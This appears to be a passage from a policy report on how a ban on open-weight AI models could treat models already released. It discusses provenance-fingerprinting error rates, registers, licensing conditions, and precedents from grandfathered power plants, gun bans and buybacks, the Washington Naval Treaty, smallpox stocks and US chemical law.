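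Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, instead use multiple-choice questions that the parent consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, since unrelated models seldom make the same mistakes. On 40 such questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave its parent's answer 39 times, while an unrelated Qwen model did so 10 times. They then tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 models. When calibrated to wrongly match 1% of unrelated pairs, the test identified 87.8% of the related ones.

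The earlier test by Nikolić and colleagues found only 19.4% at the same error rate. Much of that difference arose because the parent and suspect models often received prompts in different formats. When every model received plain prompts, Stemma found 89.8% and the best older test found 81.6%.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports matching all 76 derivatives to the correct base family out of six. But the test may have been easy, because the method always chose the closest of the six families and every model tested belonged to one of them. A register would also have to deal with files from none of its listed families.

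Comparing weights can't detect distillation, because the student shares no weights with its teacher, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately count such a pair as independent. Ancestry also doesn't show what a model can do. A weight comparison would probably link s1 to its Qwen parent easily, but s1 solved about twice as many competition problems. Exempting every proven descendant would therefore exempt the improvements that a capability limit should prevent.

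### False matches among a million files

Suppose officials use Stemma, at the setting above, to search a million files for every descendant of one banned model. If d of the files are descendants, the test gives 0.878 × d correct matches and 0.01 × (1,000,000 − d) false ones.

| True descendants | Correct matches | Missed | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 878 | 122 | 9,990 | 8% |
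| 50,000 | 43,900 | 6,100 | 9,500 | 82% |
| 200,000 | 175,600 | 24,400 | 8,000 | 96% |

The same test is therefore quite reliable for a family as large as Qwen but nearly useless, on its own, for a rare model. The 90–95% figure from Nikolić and colleagues is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the models in their collections were derivatives. A larger share of the matches would be wrong in a collection where most files were not derivatives.

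Comparing each file with many possible parents makes a false match more likely. With 100 listed models and independent errors, an unrelated file would have a 63% chance of matching at least one of them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial remedy: a method that produces a short list that should contain all the true parents at a chosen level of confidence, rather than naming just one. That could help an inspector decide what to examine next, but a court would need stronger evidence.

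A clean result on a small test also does not guarantee a low error rate. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool made no mistakes in 107 comparisons, a result they describe as "no errors at this scale". If its true error rate were 2.8%, it would still pass that test about one time in 20, but it would produce 28,000 false matches in a million unrelated files.

The test by Zhu and colleagues looks more promising for this purpose because testers can set the error rate in advance. Comparing a million files with 100 models takes 100 million comparisons. If officials accepted only p-values below one in 100 million, they should expect about one false match in total. Zhu and colleagues did obtain extremely small p-values for related pairs, but they tested only 210 pairs, and the calculation assumes ordinary training and a shared design.

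A false match could cause someone to delete a harmless model in a purge of a banned family. Under a register that exempts the descendants of permitted models, it would let in an unrelated model that nobody had approved. A purge therefore needs the stricter standard of proof. Zhang and colleagues say their test shouldn't be the only basis for enforcement, but officials could reasonably use any of these tests to select files for a closer look.

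A dispute in 2025 shows why the method has to be public. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, and no neutral body could rerun the analysis. Someone facing prosecution over a file would need the right to have an independent expert repeat the test.

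### Registers in China and the United States

China's register of generative AI services is the closest existing example. The country's 2023 Interim Measures cover both open and closed models, as Özcan and colleagues note. If a public service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The published list names each service and its provider, and had 346 entries by the end of March 2025.

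In 2024 a national standards committee added a requirement that companies building a public service on someone else's model use one that had already completed the filing process. A company therefore couldn't use an unfiled foreign model for a public service, even if it already had the weights.

Being unlisted does not make a model illegal to possess in China. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public on the mainland. The system is therefore easier to enforce than a register for private holders would be, because a public service has a known provider and officials can ask that provider which model it uses.

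New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers of advanced AI to register with the state. The register lists companies rather than models. A developer that failed to register would break the law, but people who had already downloaded its model could still use it.

In a 2023 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large AI models, so that officials would know which models existed and could regulate them later. Developers would have to register their models and give the government information about them, and leaving out a large model would break the rules. The proposal did not list models that private individuals could keep.

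A ban could borrow most from the Chinese rule on base models. It could limit hosting sites, large data centres and companies that offer AI services to registered models, and require them to name the original model behind any version they altered. Private holders could keep using harmless unregistered models without proving where the models came from.

### Conditions for keeping a banned model

Universities and government testing institutes are the obvious candidates for licences to keep larger models, but a hospital might also need extra time to replace a model that the register leaves out. Any applicant should have to show why a smaller model or a copy hosted by someone else wouldn't meet its needs.

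The licence could require the holder to keep the weights on named machines and limit how fast data can leave them. Large models are easier to protect this way because they take longer to copy. DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 GB, so a thief would need about 78 days to copy it at 100 kilobytes a second, which is fast enough for ordinary text answers. Compression would shorten that time, so the holder would also have to watch for unusual traffic.

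How much security a model warrants depends on how many other copies exist. Guarding a university's copy of gpt-oss-120b achieves little if a thief can easily get the same file elsewhere. But if the university has improved the model, its version might be the only copy. The licence should therefore require the strongest security for anything the holder adds.

Fine-tuning limits are also more practical for licence holders than for the public. Officials could cap the total compute used to train the model further and check it against the holder's chip records. They could require new safety tests after each substantial change, and separate approval for some kinds of training, such as training on weapons data. Every derivative would remain under the licence. The conditions could also cover scaffolding, because the holder would have to report the tools it connected to the model.

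Logs would record who used the model, how much computing they used and which training runs they carried out. Storing every prompt would make investigations easier, but a hospital's prompts contain patient records. The hospital could keep the contents on site for a limited time and send the authority only totals, unless an inspector had a specific reason to see more.

Inspectors could check whether anyone had altered the stored weights by comparing their hashes with those in the licence. Matching hashes wouldn't prove that no other copies existed, so inspectors would also have to rely on access records, interviews and, as in the FTC's deletion orders, sworn statements.

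The licence should also ban holders from passing the model on. Evidence from Hugging Face suggests that attaching conditions to each new copy would be unreliable. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between a model and one derived from it, and found that the two had different copyright licences in about 15% of cases. The changes tended towards looser terms, sometimes in apparent breach of the original licence.

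When the licence ends, the holder must delete the model, including backups and derivatives, because returning the file achieves nothing if the holder keeps a copy. The authority could make this easier by supplying encrypted weights and controlling the key, which it could withdraw to end access. This would work only if nobody had saved an unencrypted copy, which is a large assumption for a model that was public before the ban.

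### The British offence for image generators

Britain has considered a ban on possessing certain AI models, with an exception for approved testers. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed making it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. The maximum penalty was five years in prison.

In November 2025, while the bill was before Parliament, the government proposed an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test under safeguards whether a model would produce such images. Existing law made it a crime to create or possess the images, so a developer or charity risked committing an offence by running these tests.

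The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do, not on its size or training compute. This suits the problem because, as Casper and colleagues report, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of this kind. The offence covers the modified version but leaves the original model legal, so nobody has to delete a widely used model because some people have misused it.

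An AI ban could treat models fine-tuned for weapons design or criminal hacking in the same way. Such a rule would usefully supplement a register because it could apply to a fine-tuned model even when the parent was on the permitted list. But it wouldn't cover a general-purpose model that was dangerous without modification. It would also need broader exceptions than in the British case, because many businesses and researchers have legitimate everyday uses for a large language model, while nobody has one for a generator of child abuse images. Exempting a small group of authorised testers would not be enough.

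### Whether licences favour large institutions

A national laboratory can pay for secure machines, detailed logs and inspections, but a two-person research group or a small company probably can't. Licensing would therefore take away one of the main benefits of open weights. Casper and colleagues credit open models with spreading research more widely and decentralising power. They mention that DeepSeek-R1's release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best available. Large AI companies might also gain a commercial advantage if they could keep strong models that their smaller competitors had to delete.

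Supporters of tiered access reply that people can have different degrees of access to the same model. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety, so that developers can still share capable models under suitable conditions. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment, in which a developer gives partial access before deciding whether to publish the weights. Both ideas concern unreleased models, but a licensing system could adapt them. A public laboratory could hold the licensed copy and let approved outsiders run experiments on its machines, including ones that examine or alter the weights. A small group would then need approval for its project, but not its own secure data centre.

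This answers the objection about cost better than the one about power. The host could delay a critic's project or favour its own staff, and applicants would have to reveal their ideas to it. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by having the licensing authority decide who gets access, under published criteria and with a right of appeal, and by reserving computing time for small groups. Even then, researchers who used to experiment freely on their own copy would have to ask permission. That requirement is easier to justify for the few models that tests have shown to be dangerous than for every model above a compute threshold.

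## What happened when other bans dealt with existing stock

Legislators have had to deal with existing stock in many other bans, including those on factory equipment, guns, warships and a virus. Sometimes they let people keep what they had, and sometimes they bought it back or ordered its destruction. Economists disagree about when an exemption does more good than harm.

### When an exemption is worth having

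Shavell's *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008) gives the example of a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago to meet the pollution rules of the time. A better and cheaper scrubber is now on the market, and a new factory should install it. The old factory would pay the full price for a smaller benefit, because its existing scrubber already removes some of the smoke. If the extra reduction in smoke is worth less than the new scrubber costs, it is better to leave the old one in place.

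Shavell illustrates this with a safety device. Suppose an accident would do $700,000 of damage and the risk is 7% with the old device, so the expected harm is $49,000. A new device costs $20,000 and cuts the risk to 5%, which lowers the expected harm to $35,000. Replacement would therefore cost $55,000 in all, compared with $49,000 for keeping the old device, so the owner should keep it. The table shows how the answer changes under his other assumptions.

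| Assumption | Keep old device | Replace it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of $700,000 | $49,000 | $55,000 | keep |
| Same, but the old device needs $9,000 of maintenance | $58,000 | $55,000 | replace |
| Same as the first row, but the old device sells for $10,000 | $49,000 | $45,000 | replace |
| Harm of $900,000; a $22,000 device cuts the risk to 4% | $63,000 | $58,000 | replace |
| Same, plus $8,000 to fit the new device | $63,000 | $66,000 | keep |
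| Same, but fitting costs only $1,000 during a renovation | $63,000 | $59,000 | replace |

Shavell's argument covers only choices with lasting effects. A company can change how often it inspects a tank for leaks at any time, so there is no reason to exempt it from a new inspection rule. A user can likewise stop running a downloaded model at any time. But the systems built around the model, such as a hospital's records system, are lasting investments, and Shavell also counts staff training and reporting procedures as lasting. His reasoning therefore supports exempting the hospital much more strongly than exempting someone who only has the file on a disk.

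The case for exempting released models is also weaker than the case for exempting the old scrubber. The scrubber is worth keeping partly because an earlier law made the factory install it and it still works, so a new one would reduce smoke by less than it would in a factory with no scrubber. Shavell concludes that where no earlier standard applied, only the cost of adjusting can justify an exemption. Most open-weight models are roughly in that position, because their developers released them without having to meet any safety standard comparable to a ban.

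The benefit of a purge is limited to the harm it would prevent, which may be little if the most dangerous users keep hidden copies. Preventing harm matters more to the MIRI drafters than the cost of replacement. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, so no plausible replacement cost would persuade them to leave a truly dangerous model in use.

### Kaplow's case against exemptions

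Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor like Shavell, is much more sceptical. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow 1986) compares a change in the law to any other business risk. Governments normally leave markets to balance protection against risk with the incentive to avoid it, and he thinks they should usually do the same when the risk comes from government. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow 2003) applies this argument to products that turn out to be hazardous. A manufacturer that expects to lose money if the state bans its product has a reason to make less of it, or to check sooner whether it is dangerous, and the promise of an exemption weakens that reason.

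Shavell replies that this is true only where companies pay for whatever harm they cause. Under a regulatory standard, officials choose the scrubber, so the company can't choose a worse one in the hope of a later exemption. Competent officials would also exempt a company only when replacement would cost more than the benefit it brings. He concedes that real regulation leaves some decisions to the company, and that exemptions could distort them.

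The decision to publish a model's weights has mostly been one of them. Kaplow's argument therefore has more force for AI developers than for Shavell's factory. If everything released before a cut-off date will stay legal, a developer has a reason to release early, as ChinaTalk observed of the Chinese export proposal. But much of the loss from withdrawing a published model would fall on the clinics and small companies that use it, and they had no say in its release. They could have chosen a different tool if they had expected a ban, but they have much less influence over the danger than the developer.

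Kaplow also ranks ways to soften a ban on a hazardous product. He prefers compensation to an exemption that gives the same amount of relief, because compensation covers producers' losses without letting them continue production, as an exemption would. He considers a delay worse still, since newcomers can also use the extra time and may hurry to invest before the deadline.

If lawmakers want to soften a rule without paying anyone, he suggests that a slightly weaker rule now is often better than a full one later. The last degree of strictness usually adds the least benefit, so a rule at 90% of the ideal strictness might lose far less than 10% of the net benefit, while a delay that protects investors to the same extent would lose about 10%. For open-weight models, this favours an immediate limit on downloads and large-scale use over a complete purge in several years.

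### Power plants that stayed open

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict standards for new power plants but exempted existing ones. Congress kept an exemption for old plants when it added further requirements in 1977. Hsu (2006) recounts the reasoning that a sudden change would upset owners' expectations and discourage investment, and that pollution controls are cheaper to fit while building a plant than afterwards. *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), a discussion of a book by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, attributes the exemption to political compromises that discouraged electricity companies from updating old plants or building new ones.

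Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, explain how exempting old plants from pollution rules can prolong pollution. Only new plants have to pay for pollution controls, which gives old plants an advantage, so their owners keep them running longer than they would have with no regulation at all. The effect is stronger if owners are allowed to modernise an old plant without meeting the new standards.

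*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) studied a rule that required costly sulphur dioxide controls on new boilers but not existing ones. The exemption reduced an old boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant, the average boiler would last another 62 years instead of 25. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 48 days. The extra pollution did up to $2.5 billion of damage a year, by a rough estimate that the paper describes as conservative.

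An AI ban that exempted old models would create a similar incentive, and probably a stronger one. A company could still build a new power plant if it paid for pollution controls, but it couldn't train a new large model at any price. Anyone who wanted better AI would have to get it from the exempt models, so money and talent would move into fine-tuning and scaffolding them. The exempt models also wouldn't wear out, as old boilers eventually do.

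Shavell thinks the exemption for power plants should have had a time limit, or at least that owners should have had to justify keeping it. Old plants become more expensive to maintain, while better pollution controls raise the benefit of replacing them. He sees no such problem with exempting a house that stands 30 feet from a road where a new zoning rule requires 50. Moving the house will always be expensive, and the benefit will always be modest. Released models resemble the power plants more than the house, because new ways of enhancing them can increase the harm that an unchanged file could do.

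Power plants and houses can lose their exemption if the owner changes them too much. A typical zoning rule ends it when a renovation costs more than half the value of the building. For power plants, the main test is whether a major modification significantly increases emissions. Companies and officials have fought repeatedly in court over the difference between a major modification and routine maintenance. Shavell thinks this test is too narrow. A renovation that doesn't increase pollution can still be a good time to fit new controls, since the plant may have stopped work and engineers are already on site.

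That reason hardly applies to an AI model, where the worry is that the modification itself creates the danger. But another of Shavell's results does apply. In his mathematical model, if an exemption ends once investment passes a fixed amount, some owners invest exactly up to the limit when they would otherwise have invested more. A cap on post-training would probably produce a similar cluster of models trained to just below it. The cluster is a loss with buildings because owners skip useful renovations, but a cap on post-training is meant to hold people at that level, so the cluster does no harm if models at the cap are still safe.

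### The American assault-weapons ban

On 13 September 1994 the United States began a ten-year ban on making, transferring or possessing certain semi-automatic weapons and most magazines that held more than ten rounds. The law exempted weapons and magazines made before that date. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004) evaluated the ban for the Justice Department's research institute.

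The exempt stock was large. Americans privately owned at least 1.5 million assault weapons, and industry sources estimated that 25 million large magazines were available in 1995. The exemption also covered old magazines from abroad, and importers brought in another 4.7 million from 1995 to 2000, equal to almost a fifth of the industry's estimate.

| | Assault weapons | Large magazines |
|---|---|---|
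| Exempt stock | at least 1.5 million | 25 million, plus 4.7 million imports |
| Share of gun crime before the ban | about 2%, at most 8% | 14–26% |
| Change in criminal use afterwards | down 17–72% in six cities | steady or rising in four cities until at least the late 1990s |

The ban seems to have worked better on the weapons than on the magazines, although both had the same exemption. Koper and colleagues attribute the failure with magazines to the immense exempt stock and to imports. The magazine ban had more potential to reduce injuries, because criminals used these magazines far more often than assault weapons. The researchers could not clearly credit the law with any of the decade's fall in gun violence. They warned that it was too early for a final verdict, because with so much stock exempt, any effect would appear only gradually.

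Most of the decline in crimes with assault weapons came from assault pistols, and there was no clear fall in crimes with assault rifles. Those crimes were rare, which makes a trend hard to detect, and manufacturers had also started selling legal rifles very similar to the banned ones. The law banned 18 models and variations by name, and other weapons if they had two or more military-style features, such as a folding stock or a flash hider. Officials eventually identified 118 prohibited models and variations. A manufacturer could remove the listed features, which had little to do with how the gun worked, and sell the gun legally. A compute threshold would similarly encourage AI developers to train models just below it.

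The ban expired on 13 September 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* (2004), so it provides no evidence about an exemption that expires while the ban continues, which is the kind a cautious drafter would want for AI models. Koper and colleagues thought that if the ban lapsed, manufacturers might bring back the old designs. They thought the exempt weapons might then lose their value as rarities, and owners might sell them through undocumented channels where criminals could get them more easily. They also warned that if Congress merely discussed extending the ban to more models, prices and production of those models would rise.

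An exempt stock of ammunition magazines can shrink as people lose or break them and police seize some. Imports can add to the stock, but only with magazines made before the cut-off. By contrast, people can turn one exempt model file into a million after the ban begins, and every copy will be identical to one that existed before the ban.

### The closed register of machine guns

The United States has treated machine guns more strictly. Koper and colleagues note that legal ownership has required a federal permit since 1934. Under the Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986, civilians may own only machine guns that somebody lawfully possessed before 19 May 1986. Every later sale needs federal approval. The federal register holds roughly 175,000 of these guns.

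Crimes with registered machine guns appear to be very rare, but it is hard to say how much the 1986 law contributed, because owners had already had to register their guns and pass checks for half a century when it closed the registry to new guns. A legislature that wanted a similar register of people who hold open-weight models would have to create it after the files had spread.

The closure made the old guns valuable, and many now sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Kaplow describes the general effect, in which a ban that applies only to newcomers may leave existing holders better off than no ban would, because scarcity raises the value of what they have. The high price of the guns also keeps casual buyers away. A model file would not become scarce in the same way, since any holder could supply another copy for almost nothing. The profits would go to whoever had permission to run exempt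 models as a service.

The register identifies each gun by the serial number on its receiver, the central part that houses the firing mechanism. An owner can replace the barrel or the stock and still have the same registered gun. A model has no equivalent part, so an inspector can't identify an altered copy as easily.

The system's weakest point is the illegal conversion of legal guns. A small device, often called a switch, can turn a common, legal semi-automatic pistol into a machine gun. Federal law treats the device itself as a machine gun, but people can import one cheaply or make one on a 3D printer, and American police have recovered far more of them in recent years than they used to. An adapter (a small file of weights added to a model) would pose much the same problem for officials, except that people can send it anywhere in seconds.

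### Australia's compulsory buyback

After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and pump-action shotguns, including those that people already owned. Owners had about a year to surrender them for payment. They handed in more than 640,000 guns, perhaps a fifth of the national stock, and received around A$300 million. The federal government raised the money by temporarily increasing a health levy.

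The buyback clearly succeeded in collecting guns. Its effect on deaths is more controversial. Gun deaths fell after 1996, and mass shootings became much rarer. But gun deaths had already been falling for years, and other kinds of killing and suicide also declined, so the estimated effect depends heavily on what a researcher assumes would have happened without the buyback. Some analyses find that it saved many lives, particularly by reducing suicide, while others find no clear break in the trend. Mass shootings are too rare to settle the question statistically. The new laws also introduced licensing, registration and storage rules, which makes it hard to isolate the buyback's effect.

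The payments fit Kaplow's preference for compensation over exemption, because owners recovered some of their loss and the guns went out of use. They also gave people a reason to comply, which an order to delete a model without compensation would lack. But gun owners gave up a physical object in return for payment, whereas someone who surrendered a model could keep a copy, or make a thousand copies and claim payment for each. A state could more sensibly pay nothing for the file and instead cover a hospital's costs of moving to a permitted model, since it can check those costs from invoices.

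The buyback did not bring in everything. In 2017 a national amnesty that offered no payment collected more than 50,000 further guns, of many types, that people had held illegally or never registered. Each gun handed in reduced the remaining stock by one, but people could use the last few hidden copies of a model to replace all the deleted ones.

### Warships that governments could keep but not rebuild

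MIRI's book draft mentions the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for naming what must be eliminated, but the treaty also named the ships each country could keep. Britain could keep 22 battleships and battlecruisers, the United States 18, and Japan, France and Italy 10 each. The treaty limited each replacement ship to 35,000 tons, and the total tonnage of replacements to 525,000 each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan.

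The Washington Naval Treaty's rule on rebuilding retained ships is the closest historical parallel to a cap on post-training. Governments could add up to 3,000 tons to each ship, but only to protect it against air or submarine attack. With a few exceptions, they could not change the side armour or the calibre, number or general type of mounting of the main guns.

The allowance was 7% of the weight of Britain's *Hood*, at about 41,200 tons, and 14% of the weight of an older American battleship of 22,000 tons. MIRI's post-training cap is also a fixed amount, but it favours small models far more strongly, because models vary in size much more than battleships did. Unlike the cap, the naval rule also limited the purpose of a change. An AI ban could copy this by allowing training that repairs a model's safeguards and prohibiting training that improves its hacking. Inspectors would find this much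 harder to check than an extra gun turret, which is visible from the shore, because a single fine-tuning run can change several abilities at once.

Even the naval rule led to arguments about improvements it had not clearly covered. American officials wanted to raise the maximum firing angle of their old guns, which would extend the guns' range without changing their number or calibre. Britain objected that this broke the treaty. Scaffolding is a similar case under a cap on training, because it can make a model more capable without training it further.

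The powers that signed the Washington treaty scrapped dozens of old and unfinished ships. They then competed in building cruisers, whose total number the treaty did not limit, until a 1930 treaty restricted those as well. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the Washington treaty ended in December 1936.

While the Washington Naval Treaty lasted, governments could trust its list of the ships each country could keep, because battleships take years to build and are almost impossible to hide, and five states owned all the ships covered. None of this is true of a downloaded model, although it is partly true of the very large data centres that train new ones.

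### Two licensed stocks of smallpox virus

After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples of the virus or sent them to one of two approved centres, in the United States and the Soviet Union. An expert committee recommended destroying the remaining stocks by the end of 1993. That date passed, as did later ones in 1995, 1999 and 2002, and the World Health Assembly has continued to put off the decision.

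The argument for keeping the smallpox virus has always been that scientists need it to develop new vaccines, antiviral drugs and tests, in case someone has a secret stock or the disease returns some other way. The argument for destroying it is that an accident or theft at one of the centres could restart the disease. Each postponement was defensible on its own, but the only two holders were also powerful states with a say in the decision, and there was always more research to do. Licensed laboratories that keep a dangerous AI model would probably also ask for more time to do research when their deadline arrived.

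Licensing reduced the number of known holders from dozens to two, but it did not make the inventory complete. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health, near Washington, and two contained live virus. The vials had been there the whole time the United States believed it had only one stock. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union also produced smallpox as a weapon in the 1980s, while it was one of the two approved holders.

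Scientists have since published the smallpox virus's genetic sequence, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. Destroying the last vials would therefore no longer guarantee that nobody could obtain the virus again. Rebuilding a virus is still harder than restoring a deleted model, because it takes a specialist laboratory and considerable skill, while a model is available again as soon as somebody uploads a copy.

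### Chemicals already on the market

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they made a new chemical. It did not require anyone to review the chemicals already in use, and about 62,000 of them stayed on the market without a safety assessment.

To restrict a chemical already on the market under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable and that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy. In 1989, after ten years of work, it tried to ban most uses of asbestos. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the agency hadn't properly considered milder measures. In its first forty years under the Act, the EPA restricted only a handful of existing chemicals.

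Congress rewrote the law in 2016. It removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome remedy and ordered the EPA to evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule, with at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way within three and a half years. Companies also had to report which listed chemicals they had recently made or imported. Fewer than half of the about 86,000 chemicals then on the inventory turned out to be in active use. A company that wants to resume making or importing an inactive chemical must notify the agency first.

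That last step would suit a register of AI models. Hosting sites and data centres could report which exempt models people use, and officials could suspend downloads of the others without harming many users. Officials could then focus on models that are widely used or close to the danger threshold. The earlier failure came mainly from the burden of proof. If officials must prove that an exempt model is dangerous before they can restrict it, and courts then ask whether a milder rule would have been enough, most exemptions will probably become permanent.

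Chemicals are easier to supervise than open-weight models in two respects. Their manufacturers are mostly identifiable companies that need factories and customers, so officials know whom to ask. Also, people can make a released model more dangerous by writing better software around it, which they can't do with a chemical, although scientists may discover that a chemical is more toxic than they had thought.

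### How much these cases say about models

Officials could count most of these stocks, at least roughly, and holders couldn't copy what they had for free, so the successes are weak evidence that a purge or a register of models would work. Australia collected hundreds of thousands of guns and the naval powers scrapped their ships, but those removals permanently reduced the stock. The failures are more informative. A ban on magazines stalled because 25 million old ones remained in circulation, and a ban on a model file that has been downloaded millions of times and can be copied for free is likely to face at least as much trouble. Officials also overlooked live smallpox in their own storage room for decades, so they will overlook copies of a model too.

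The comparison is less discouraging for the largest models. A pistol needs only cheap ammunition, but a model like Kimi K3 needs a cluster of expensive chips to run well, and officials can look for the chips. The gun and magazine bans are therefore a better guide to what would happen with small models, which people can run on equipment they already own.
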